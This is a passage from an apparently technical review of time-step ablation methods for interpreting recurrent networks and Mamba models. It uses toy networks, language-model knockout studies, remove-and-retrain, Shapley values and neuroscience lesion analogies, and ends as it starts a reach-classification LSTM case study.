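State replacement removes the past only if it covers the full state. If an experimenter sets an LSTM's hidden state to zero but leaves the memory cell unchanged, the network computes its next hidden state largely from the cell, which restores most of the memory. In a Mamba model, the experimenter has to overwrite both the recurrent state of every layer and the recent inputs that the convolutions store.

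Cutting one step off from another is well defined only if the output is a sum with a separate term for each input. State-space models have such a sum. For one channel of a Mamba layer, writing out the update gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} M_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad M_{t,s} = C_t\, \bar A_t\, \bar A_{t-1} \cdots \bar A_{s+1}\, \bar B_s,$$

where $M_{t,s}$ is the weight of step $s$ in the output at step $t$. Setting this one number to zero removes step $s$ from that output, but $x_s$ stays in the state and still reaches every other output. In a GRU or an LSTM, the inputs pass through gates and tanh functions together, so the output has no separate term for $x_s$ to remove.

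Masking the first $k$ inputs amounts to a state replacement. Every sequence then gives the network the same $k$ fillers, so the state after step $k$ is the same for all of them. Masking the last inputs leaves the early ones in the state, but they have to survive all the updates on filler inputs before the network answers. (A later section applies early and late masking to a network that classifies reaches.)

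### The size of the effect

If $S_i$ is the intact network's score on sequence $i$ and $S_i'$ its score after the ablation, the effect is

$$\Delta_i = S_i - S_i', \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i.$$

A positive effect means that the ablation lowered the score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, each $\Delta_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, and opposite changes cancel in the average. An ablation that spoils 30 right answers and corrects 30 wrong ones has an average effect of zero, although it changed 60 answers.

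Studies of language models often measure the probability of the correct word before and after an ablation, $p$ and $p'$, and report the relative change, $(p' - p)/p$, which is negative when the ablation does harm. A probability of 0.2 can fall by at most 100% but can rise by 400%, so a few sequences with low starting probabilities can dominate the average.

### Arrival and storage in the two-unit network

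Left intact, the two-unit memory network always recovers the cue $c$ from the sign of its first coordinate after step 5. If we count a first coordinate of zero as a coin toss, its accuracy after each ablation, in per cent, is:

| Operation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input set to zero | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Step deleted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
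| State set to zeros | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| State taken from a sequence with the opposite cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking the input affects the answer only at step 1, when the cue arrives. Replacing the state affects the answer at steps 1 to 4, because the state carries the cue, and at step 5, because the replacement overwrites what the readout is about to use. Replacing the state only at step 3 would show that it carried something the answer needed, but not whether that information arrived at step 1, 2 or 3. In a task this simple, replacing the state at each step in turn would show when the cue arrived, because the effect would begin at that step. With several relevant inputs, the effect begins at the first and gives little information about when the others arrived.

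The row for deleted steps shows why blanking a step differs from deleting it. Steps 2 to 5 have blank inputs, yet deleting any one of them reduces accuracy to chance, because the state has rotated a quarter turn too little when the network answers. Deletion therefore measures a step's content and the network's sensitivity to timing together.

### What to put in place of the removed value

The filler itself can also lower accuracy. In the two-unit network an empty input is zero, so masking with zero changes nothing at step 3. A filler of +1 there would make the final first coordinate $c - 1$. That is −2 when the cue is −1, which still gives the right answer, and 0 when the cue is +1, so accuracy falls to 75% even though the step had no information to remove.

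Zero is not always a neutral value. In the running-parity task, a network processes an input masked with zero as a real zero bit. A network that computes parity perfectly will then be right whenever the original bit was zero and wrong whenever it was one. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though the original bit fully determines whether each answer is right.

Replacing a state with its mean over many sequences removes what is specific to one sequence and keeps what is typical across sequences. With balanced cues, the mean state of the two-unit network is zero at every step. If 80% of the cues are +1, the mean state at step 1 is $(0.6, 0)$, and inserting it there makes the network always answer +1. Accuracy is then 80%, a drop of 20 points, compared with 50 points when zeros are inserted. The mean also has to come from the step being replaced. Inserting the step-1 mean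 at step 3 gives a final state of $(-0.6, 0)$, and accuracy drops to 20%.

Adding noise to a state often removes only part of the information. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate of the two-unit state, the network is still right 84% of the time. A standard deviation of 10 lowers accuracy to 54%, but it also pushes the state far outside its usual range. This does no further harm in a linear network, but in a trained network it may disrupt computations unrelated to the variable of interest.

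A state from another sequence is at least one that the network really produces. In the two-unit network, a state from a sequence with the opposite cue flips every answer, so accuracy falls by 100 points. Zeros remove the cue without supplying a wrong one, so accuracy falls by 50 points, to chance. If the experimenter draws the other sequence at random, it has the same cue half the time, and average accuracy is 50%, as with zeros. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to check whether each answer follows the cue of the sequence that supplied the state.

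Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used values from another sequence in the opposite direction, to restore information. They gave Mamba-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved its internal vectors. Then they swapped the subject for Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer, and put single vectors from the first run into the second. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in the first run, $p^*$ its probability in the second, and $p^*_{\text{restored}}$ its probability after one vector has been put back, the measure is

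$$\text{IE} = \frac{p^*_{\text{restored}} - p^*}{p - p^*}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, $p^* = 0.1$ and a restored value of 0.45, restoring the vector recovers half of what the swap removed. Earlier work on Transformers corrupted the subject with noise, but Sharma and colleagues preferred the swap because it keeps the model in states that natural text produces. Across 400 facts, the vectors that recovered most were at the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. These vectors belong to the residual stream, not to the state the model carries from token to token.

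### Leaving words out of a sentence

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, used deletion to estimate how much each word contributes to a network's representation of a sentence. Their omission score for word $i$ of sentence $S$ is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\; h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big),$$

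where $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without the word and $h_{\text{end}}$ is the state at the end-of-sentence symbol. The score is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

One study measured omission scores in a network with two GRUs that shared word vectors and learned from image captions. One GRU predicted a vector describing the image, and the other predicted the next word. In the image GRU, nouns had high omission scores, adjectives had lower ones, and verbs and function words had low ones. Removing most kinds of words affected the next-word GRU more evenly, and it was relatively more sensitive to determiners and prepositions. For one caption, the image that best matched the full sentence showed a pizza on a plate. When "pizza" was removed, the best match showed a table with salad-like dishes.

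The omission score measures a change in the state, not in the answer, so the retrieved images are a useful supplement. In the two-unit network, deleting an empty step turns the final state by 90 degrees, so a step without content gets an omission score of 1. The score also ignores the length of the state vector. If leaving out a word halved every coordinate of the state, the score would be 0, even in a network that stores information by magnitude, as the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues did. A difference in training also weakens the comparison between the two GRUs. The next-word GRU predicts at every step, so training puts less pressure on it to keep an early word until the end of the sentence, and the score uses only the final state.

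### How far back a language model's context matters

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, directly measured how changing the preceding words affects a model's predictions. They trained LSTM language models on newspaper text and Wikipedia articles, then kept the weights fixed and changed the words only at test time. They scored predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so higher values are worse.

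In the basic experiment, the model received only the last $n$ words before the word it had to predict. This too is a state replacement, because the network's starting state replaces the state built up from all earlier words. With 150 words of newspaper text, or 250 words of Wikipedia, perplexity was only about 1% higher than with the whole preceding text. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only about the last ten words, while predicting infrequent words required more than 200.

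Other changes removed only one property of the distant text. Shuffling all the words more than 50 positions back did not affect perplexity, but replacing them with a random passage of the same length did. The model was therefore using the identity of the distant words but not their order.

Khandelwal and colleagues also deleted words by type, which shortens the context as well as removing the words. To separate the two effects, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen words as a control. In newspaper text, deleting every noun, verb, adjective and adverb more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for the control. Deleting all the other words beyond that distance raised it by about 15%, about the same as deleting as many words at random.

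The measured effect depends on the choice of operation. When a target word had already occurred within the last 50 words, so that the model could repeat it, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity on the target by almost 9%. Replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%, presumably because a wrong word disrupts prediction more than a missing one. When the target had occurred only further back, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by just 2%, while removing the whole distant context raised it by 12%. The model seems to have predicted these targets from the general topic rather than from a particular earlier occurrence.

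### Cutting the flow between tokens in Mamba

A Transformer's attention weights set how much information each position takes from each earlier one, so an experimenter can set a single weight to zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced this method as attention knockout. In the middle to upper layers, blocking the last position of a factual prompt from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the prediction by up to 60%.

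Sharma and colleagues wanted to do the same in Mamba, but a nonlinear function follows the convolution in each layer, which makes one token's share hard to isolate. So they used a coarser operation. In ten neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced what a token fed into the convolution and the recurrent update with the average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This is input masking inside the layers, and it blocks the token's contribution to all later tokens.

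Across 700 facts, masking words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% when done in the early to middle layers. Masking the subject also lowered it, both in the early layers and around layers 43 to 48. However, masking a token also altered the tokens between it and the end of the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues could not tell what the last token received directly from the masked one.

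Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, made the finer cut by setting $M_{t,s}$ to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used 672 facts that every model in their main comparison completed correctly, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In both generations of Mamba, cutting the subject off from the last token lowered the probability of the right answer most when made in layers somewhat past the middle, as in Transformers. Cutting only the third of the channels whose state decays most slowly had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting only the third whose state decays fastest had little or no effect. This is expected, because a channel that keeps half its state at each step has less than 0.1% left after ten steps, so there is almost nothing to cut.

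Removing time step $s$ does not remove all the information from token $s$. In a Mamba layer, the $x_s$ in the formula is the output of the convolution, so it already contains traces of the tokens just before $s$. Token $s$ likewise leaves traces in the next few positions, which the cut does not remove. Endy and colleagues say that their method can't account for the convolution, but they wrongly describe the convolution as independent of other tokens. Information can also move from the subject to a word in between at one layer, then from that word to the last token at a higher layer.

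When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's contribution to its own output in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer unexpectedly rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The models had already completed all these facts correctly, so the cut could raise their confidence but not their accuracy. Endy and colleagues do not explain this increase. They note that a knockout puts the model in an artificial situation, so any change in probability might come from the intervention itself, though they think this is less likely because the effects are concentrated in particular layers.

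### Fixed weights and retrained weights

All the operations so far keep the trained weights. Many papers instead use "ablation" to mean removing a part or an input and retraining the network without it. The retrained network can learn another way to do the task, so the two procedures measure different things.

In the two-unit network, the fixed-weight and retrained effects can differ greatly. Suppose the cue appears at step 1 and again at step 2. The final state is then $(c, -c)$, where the first coordinate comes from step 1 and the second from step 2. The readout uses only the first coordinate, so masking step 1 leaves $(0, -c)$ and accuracy falls to chance, a fixed-weight effect of 50 points. If we retrain the readout on sequences with step 1 masked, it can learn to use the second coordinate with its sign reversed. Every answer is then right again, so the retrained effect is zero. The original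 network therefore depends on step 1, even though the task can be solved without it.

Khandelwal and colleagues compared the two procedures with real text. Limiting their fixed LSTM to 13 words of context raised perplexity by 25%. Chelba and colleagues had reported in 2017 that an LSTM language model trained with 13 words of context came within about 8% of one with unlimited context. The two studies also differed in how they trained their networks, so not all of the gap is due to retraining. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the losses they measured as upper bounds, because a model trained with such changes would probably perform better under them.

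It is less clear which procedure lies behind a striking result from Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaState*. They worked with diffusion language models, which begin with a fully masked text and fill it in over many denoising steps. Standard models of this kind pass only the chosen words from one step to the next and discard their internal vectors. Xia and colleagues kept such a model frozen and added a recurrent memory of 64 slots with 1,024 numbers each, which small trained modules update through gates like those of a GRU. A time step here is one denoising step, not the reading of one word. For the ablation, they set the previous memory to zero at every step. The accuracies on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, were:

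| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| With the memory | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| With the previous memory set to zero | 62.6 | 77.6 |

The paper reports a loss of 15.9 points for LLaDA, measured from the score of the language model alone. Measured from the score with the memory intact, the loss is 16.9 points. For Dream, the difference from the score with the memory intact is 0.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation across random seeds (0.67 for Dream with the memory).

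LLaDA's score drops by far more than losing the information in the memory can explain, because the language model alone scores 78.5 without such a memory. Most of the drop must therefore come from what the added modules do when the memory is empty.

Why the modules do harm when their memory is empty depends on whether Xia and colleagues retrained them. If the weights were fixed, the modules had learned to adjust LLaDA's input using a filled memory, and the harm would come from replacing that memory with zeros, which led to unsuitable adjustments. If the modules were retrained with the memory always at zero, they could have learned to make almost no adjustment, which is how they start out, yet the result would still have been 15.9 points worse than LLaDA alone. The ablation would then show what happens when such modules are trained without a memory, not what the memory contributes in the full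 system. Xia and colleagues say the ablations share the same training set-up of 50,000 samples, which suggests retraining, but they don't state it outright.

They connect the difference between the two models to the size of the memory vectors, whose average norm is about 52 for LLaDA and 31 for Dream, and conclude that the memory contributes more in LLaDA. But a larger vector need not hold more useful information, and their own probe found no such difference. The probe, a simple linear scorer, ranked candidate numbers by how well they matched the memory. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct intermediate results (the average of one divided by the rank) was 0.663 for LLaDA and 0.664 for Dream, against 0.434 and 0.473 for the best controls. The intermediate results were therefore about equally readable from both memories, although emptying the memory lowered LLaDA's score by 16.9 points and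 Dream's by half a point.

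## What a time-step ablation shows

Experimenters usually conclude that a network uses information from a time step if masking that step lowers accuracy, and that it doesn't if accuracy holds. Both conclusions need further premises. The first does because accuracy can fall for other reasons, as in LLaDA's large drop with an emptied memory, only a small part of which could be explained by lost information.

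### How accuracy can fall when no information is lost

To attribute a drop to lost information, an experimenter has to assume that the ablation removed only information and that the rest of the computation stayed within what training covered. A network with one state number and a gate shows how these assumptions can fail. Its update is the one that Mamba reduces to in the simplest case,

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t,$$

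and its gate $g_t$ is 1 for inputs below 2 and 0 for inputs above 2. The cue, +1 or −1, arrives at step 1 and enters the state through the open gate. Steps 2 to 5 bring distractors, which are random numbers between 3 and 5 that have nothing to do with the cue. They close the gate, so the state still holds the cue after step 5, and its sign is always the right answer.

Replacing the distractor at step 3 with zero opens the gate and sets the state to zero. Accuracy falls to 50%, although step 3 contained no information about the answer. Training could not have prevented this, because the network never received a zero during training.

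In other tasks, the network has learned a meaning for zero. Dräger's copying networks received zero at every step after the instruction, while they were producing output. If the fourth of the eight symbols were replaced with zero, the network might behave as if it were time to produce output, and we would then learn little from a wrong copy about how it stores that symbol. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has been trained to treat it that way.

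In a recurrent network the disturbance also spreads to later steps. If the update is linear, with recurrent weights $W$ and input weights $v$, masking step $s$ with a filler $m$ displaces the state at a later step $t$ by

$$h'_t - h_t = W^{t-s}\, v\,(m - x_s).$$

If each step multiplies the displacement by 0.9, about 12% of it is left after twenty steps, whereas a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly seven times its original size. The two-unit memory network only rotates its state, so the length of the displacement never changes. In a network with gates or tanh units, the factor depends on the state itself, so one unusual state can lead to others. The network may then answer wrongly because it is processing later inputs from states it has never been in.

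### Controls for disturbance

One control is to mask the same number of steps known to be uninformative, using the same filler. In the gated network, masking step 2, 4 or 5 with zero also lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the drop at step 3 can't be evidence of information there. Khandelwal and colleagues deleted random words for the same purpose. An experimenter can subtract the control effect from the effect of interest only if both leave accuracy above chance. If the control already reduces accuracy to chance, masking an informative step can't lower it further.

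Another control is to try several replacement values, including ones the network normally receives at that step. In the gated network, accuracy stays at 100% with a filler of 4 or a distractor from another sequence, but falls to 50% with fillers of 0 and +1. If the step supplied information needed for the answer, a value from a sequence with a different answer should also reduce accuracy.

It also helps to check whether the later states stay near normal ones. For each masked sequence, the experimenter can measure the distance from its state at step $t$ to the nearest state at that step in a large set of ordinary sequences, then compare this with the same distance for fresh ordinary sequences. Measuring the distance from the average state instead can mislead. The gated network's ordinary states are +1 and −1, so their average is zero, which is also where masking with zero puts the state. The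 disturbed state would then appear typical even though no ordinary sequence produces it.

Even the nearest-state check can miss a problem. A filler of +1 at step 3 sets the gated network's state to +1, just as a cue of +1 would. That state is normal but wrong for half the sequences. Only trying a different filler reveals that the replacement value caused the drop.

### Silencing a brain area

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they briefly silence part of a brain. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested this with skills that survive permanent damage to the silenced area. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and counted a trial as successful if the gap was within 20% of the target. Then they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats. Performance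 dropped sharply and the paw movements became disordered. But in an earlier experiment, rats with permanent damage to a larger part of the motor cortex could still do the task when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that had both treatments failed under the lowest concentration of the drug but performed normally ten days after the permanent lesion.

They found the same discrepancy in zebra finches. Five birds with a permanent lesion of a small area called Nif sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Five others, given muscimol in Nif, produced something like the babble of young birds. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to a song area called HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

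Nif normally excites HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, and analysed the four of eleven birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side. HVC's resting activity fell at once and recovered over hours. By the second day the song was back to its old individual form, so the birds had not needed to relearn anything. By the third day, the pattern of HVC activity during song differed from the original by no more than the usual drift of the recordings.

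Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour requires its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies essential information or computation. A step in a recurrent network can also be permissive. The empty steps of the two-unit network carry no information, but deleting one leaves the state a quarter turn short. Swapping inputs between sequences can distinguish the two roles. If replacing an input with zero makes the answer wrong, but replacing it with the corresponding input from any other sequence does not, the network needs some normal input at that step but not that particular one.

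A time-step ablation is only partly comparable to a lesion, because a brain can readjust after a loss, while a network with fixed weights responds the same way however often the experimenter masks the step. In Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC, removing the excitation from Nif made activity die out early, and lowering the neurons' firing thresholds restored it. Replacing a state with its average instead of zeros may have a similar effect in an artificial network.

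The size of the disturbance probably matters as well. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes an experiment on four birds whose Nif fibres responded to light. Shining light on the ends of these fibres changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds, but 200 milliseconds of light during singing had no significant effect on the song. The drug acted for much longer, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

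### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy for unfamiliar inputs, called remove-and-retrain. They remove the inputs from both the training and test data, then train a new network from scratch. The method tests importance estimates, which rank inputs by how much they matter to a model. If a ranking is good, removing the inputs it ranks highest should sharply reduce the retrained networks' accuracy.

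An image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with the average colour. Classifiers trained on images damaged in this way reached 63.53%, so missing information did not cause most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy. In the same retraining test, several popular methods for estimating pixel importance did no better than a random ranking.

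A small artificial dataset makes the comparison easier to follow. Each example has sixteen features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\,z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0),$$

where $z$ determines the label and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero. The other twelve features contain only noise. Hooker and colleagues removed these twelve first. A fixed linear model got worse quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative features began to go. They treat the fixed model's decline as misleading, since it makes a completely wrong ranking look good.

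But the fixed model did depend on those twelve features. The noise term $\eta$ enters all sixteen, so the fitted model uses the twelve to subtract the noise from the other four, and its least-squares weights on the twelve are generally not zero. Masking them leaves the noise in, although a retrained model can cancel it using the four informative features alone. The fixed-weight test therefore correctly showed what the model used, even though only the retrained test showed where the data hold the information.

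Researchers widely use remove-and-retrain but still dispute its scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in these scores. Such a bias could arise because a blurry ranking removes whole patches, while a sharp one removes scattered points that a retrained network can fill in from their neighbours. Time series would have the same problem because neighbouring steps are often similar. A retrained network can also learn from information that the masking adds. If the most important steps of each sequence come early in one class and late in the other, the network can infer the class from which steps are masked.

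Retraining produces a different network, so it can't replace the controls above. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundant inputs because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed.

### How accuracy can hold when the network uses a step

Redundancy is the main threat to the second conclusion. Suppose the two-unit memory network receives its cue $c$ at step 1 and again at step 5. The state left by the first cue has rotated a full turn by step 5, so the two cues add up to a final state of $(2c, 0)$. Masking either cue leaves $(c, 0)$, and every answer is still right, but masking both leaves $(0, 0)$, and accuracy falls to 50%. Someone who masked only one step at a time would conclude that the network used neither cue.

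The interaction term measures this discrepancy. If $\Delta(A)$ is the effect of masking the steps in $A$, then

$$I(A, B) = \Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

The interaction between two time steps is the accuracy lost by masking both, minus the accuracy lost by masking each alone. It is positive when masking both does more harm than the separate effects would suggest. For example, if masking either step alone has no effect but masking both lowers accuracy by 50 points, the interaction is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points. The interaction is negative when the answer requires both steps together. If the task is to report the product of two random symbols, each +1 or −1, masking either one already reduces accuracy to chance, so the interaction is 50 − 50 − 50 = −50 points.

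The interaction depends on the scale of measurement. In the repeated-cue example, the first coordinate has a size of 2 in the intact network, 1 after one masking and 0 after both. On this scale, each masking has an effect of 1, both together have an effect of 2, and the interaction is zero. The network uses both showings, but accuracy doesn't reflect this because the readout depends only on the sign. How far the answer is from changing is therefore worth recording, as well as whether it changed. This won't reveal every backup, though. If the network limited its coordinates to between −1 and 1, the final state would be $(c, 0)$ whether one cue or two arrived.

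The brain has redundant parts too. Monkeys' eye movements depend on the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which both connect directly to the circuit that drives the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of methods for disabling brain areas in animals, reports that permanently losing either area causes only temporary problems, while losing both causes lasting ones. The review cites this as a case where temporary and permanent lesions have produced different results, so a study that used only one method could reach the wrong conclusion.

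### Averaging over sets of steps

An experimenter who suspects redundancy can measure a step's effect with various other steps already masked, and average. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this over all possible orders in which one could mask the steps. For $T$ steps, the value of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(T - |S| - 1)!}{T!}\,\big[\Delta(S \text{ and } i) - \Delta(S)\big],$$

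where the sum runs over every set $S$ of steps that leaves out $i$. The values of all the steps add up to the effect of masking everything. With two steps, half the weight goes to masking $i$ first and half to masking it second, so each showing of the repeated cue gets (0 + 50)/2 = 25 points. The Shapley value thus gives credit to redundant steps that single masking misses.

It does not show how the steps work together. The last row of this table adds a network that has to report two symbols and scores half a point for each:

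| Task | Mask A | Mask B | Mask both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue at A and B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Product of the symbols at A and B | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 25 |
| Report both symbols separately | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three tasks, although either step is enough in the first, both are required in the second, and each matters separately in the third. Shapley values are useful for ranking many steps that may be redundant, but much less useful for working out a mechanism.

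The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Fifty steps have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so people sample random orders of the steps instead, and each order takes fifty runs per sequence. Grouping the steps into five segments of ten leaves only 32 subsets, few enough to run in full. A harder problem is that the average includes many runs with nearly every step masked. Those inputs are the least like the training data, so the average may contain more disturbance from unfamiliar inputs than the single maskings it is meant to improve on.

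### Necessity and sufficiency

Masking a segment tests whether it is necessary for the answer. Keeping only that segment and masking everything else tests whether it is sufficient. With the repeated cue, step 1 is sufficient but not necessary, since the network can answer from either showing. With the product of two symbols, each symbol is necessary but neither is sufficient. So we can't infer the result of one test from the result of the other.

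A time step can fail both tests and still matter. Suppose a network raises an alarm when it has received at least two warning signals, and a sequence contains three. The alarm still sounds if any one signal is masked, but not if only one is left. No single signal is necessary or sufficient, even though the network counts all three.

A segment can also be sufficient without affecting the intact network's answer. Suppose a network stores the most recent cue and overwrites any earlier one. With the same cue at steps 1 and 5, its answer comes from step 5, but it would answer correctly from step 1 alone. Conflicting cues can distinguish this network from the two-unit one. With +1 at step 1 and −1 at step 5, the overwriting network always answers −1, while the cues cancel in the two-unit network, which is equally likely to answer +1 or −1. If the cues always agreed in training, these sequences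 are also unfamiliar, but both inputs have ordinary values.

Sufficiency tests usually disturb the network more, because they mask most of the sequence. When Hooker and colleagues kept only a random tenth of the pixels, their fixed classifier almost always failed, but a retrained one was fairly accurate. A failed sufficiency test with fixed weights is therefore weak evidence that the segment lacks the information. A successful test is better evidence that the segment contains it, provided the fillers don't favour the right answer.

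### Recovery before the answer

Accuracy can also hold because the network recovers before it has to respond. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found this in mice that had to remember whether to lick left or right until a go signal. During the wait, activity in ALM, a region at the front of the cortex, predicts the choice. Li and colleagues used light to silence ALM on one side of the brain for half a second. Silencing that lasted until the go signal biased the mice's choices. Silencing that ended at least 0.3 seconds earlier had very little effect, because the activity had returned to its normal course by the time of the signal.

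The recovery depended on information from the other side. When Li and colleagues silenced both sides, the difference between left and right trials did not come back. An experimenter who silenced only one side early in the wait might have concluded that the area was irrelevant to the memory.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, repeated the one-sided silencing in 79 sessions with 27 mice. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials after silencing, compared with 83.9% without it. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between the two kinds of trial had recovered to 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 normally. The results varied a lot between sessions. In some, each side kept its memory while the other was silent, and the silenced side recovered well. In others, silencing the left side also erased the memory on the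 right, and neither side recovered.

That second group is a problem for inferring redundancy from probes. Chen and colleagues could predict the coming lick with linear decoders fitted to either side, so both sides carried the information. In some sessions, however, the right side's copy depended on continuing input from the left, so it disappeared when the left side's copy did and couldn't serve as a backup. Only silencing revealed whether the right side's copy was independent.

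Recovery also complicates comparisons between early and late steps. Suppose a disturbance moves a network's state by 0.8, each later step halves the displacement, and the readout tolerates a displacement of up to 0.15. The displacement is still too large after two steps, at 0.2, but harmless after three, at 0.1. The disturbance then causes errors only if it comes within two steps of the answer, whatever information the disturbed step contains. Late steps can therefore look more important just because the network has less time to recover, so a control segment has to be about as far from the answer as the segment of interest. Masking an uninformative step at several distances from the answer shows how long recovery takes.

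After an ablation, a network can return to normal states without having kept the information. Suppose its state always settles at +1 or −1. If the ablation erases the cue, the state will still settle at one of these values, but half the time it will be the wrong one. To tell whether the network has kept the information, the experimenter has to check whether the state returns to the value it would have had in the same sequence without the ablation.

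### Tests against known informative steps

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested how well these methods work on 70 synthetic datasets where the important steps were known in advance. A typical sequence had 50 steps with 50 features each. In a known region, they added 1 to the features of one class and subtracted 1 from those of the other. They trained LSTMs and other networks to tell the classes apart, kept models with over 95% accuracy, and applied methods that score each input's importance, some based on gradients and some on ablation.

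They then masked the highest-scoring inputs and measured how much accuracy fell without retraining. They drew the replacement values from the random process that had generated the data, so that the networks would not receive unfamiliar values. For LSTMs, masking by importance score lowered accuracy no faster than masking in random order. Across all the networks, the scoring methods that caused the steepest drops usually had the lowest precision (the share of high-scoring inputs that were informative) and the lowest recall (the share of informative inputs that scored highly). A steep drop in accuracy was therefore poor evidence that a method had found the right inputs.

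The methods were better at finding informative steps than at finding the informative features within them, often giving nearly every feature of an important step a high score. Ismail and colleagues improved the scores considerably by first masking whole steps, measuring how much each masking changed the importance scores, and then comparing features within the steps that mattered. This gives some support for ablating whole steps, but it tests a way of correcting importance scores and does not directly test the two conclusions.

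Even when each replacement value is typical by itself, redrawing half the informative region produces a combination of values that the network never received in training. If neighbouring values are related, drawing a value independently also breaks that relation.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also uses synthetic data. It compares ablation-based scores with the known locations of the informative features to investigate why evaluation results can differ between classes. A simple detector can produce such a difference. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a sequence contains a pulse and "no" if it doesn't. Masking the pulse with zeros changes every "yes" to "no", while masking the same steps in a sequence without a pulse changes nothing. Yet the network needs the input at those steps to answer correctly in both cases.

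*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a software package for such tests, because each study had been writing its own. The package adds a class-specific feature to a background signal and records the window where the feature lies. Its measures include relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of the total importance score that falls inside the window. Another is relevance rank accuracy, which for a window of *n* points is the share of the *n* top-scoring points that fall inside it.

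These measures compare a method's results with the data, but Ismail and colleagues note that a model might not need every informative input. Suppose the window covers steps 21 to 30 and a network uses only step 21. Ablating one step at a time would correctly show an effect only at step 21. The mass accuracy would be perfect, but the rank accuracy could be as low as 10%, depending on how the software orders the steps with zero effect. A network built by hand avoids this ambiguity, because its equations determine which steps it uses.

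## Probes and ablations together on a network that classifies reaches

With real data, nobody knows in advance which time steps a network should use, but an experimenter can still run a probe and an ablation on the same network and check whether the results are consistent. Xie and colleagues did this with an LSTM that classifies the direction of a reach from brain recordings. They first posted the study in 2024 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

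### The recordings and the network

The recordings come from one macaque doing a reaching task, described in DANDI Archive's *Area2_Bump* (2022). The monkey moved a cursor with a handle, and after a delay it reached from the centre to a target. On some trials the handle bumped the monkey's arm before the reach. Electrodes recorded 65 neurons in area 2 of the somatosensory cortex, a region concerned with touch and limb position. Chowdhury, Glaser and Miller reported that activity in area 2 encodes the movement of the whole arm (*Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm*, 2020).

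Xie and colleagues used 193 neural recordings, each from a reach in one of eight directions. Each recording had 600 time steps, with one number per neuron at each step. They trained a 20-unit LSTM on 115 of the recordings for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the other 78. The network classified 74% of the test recordings correctly, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and began to overfit at around epoch 100.

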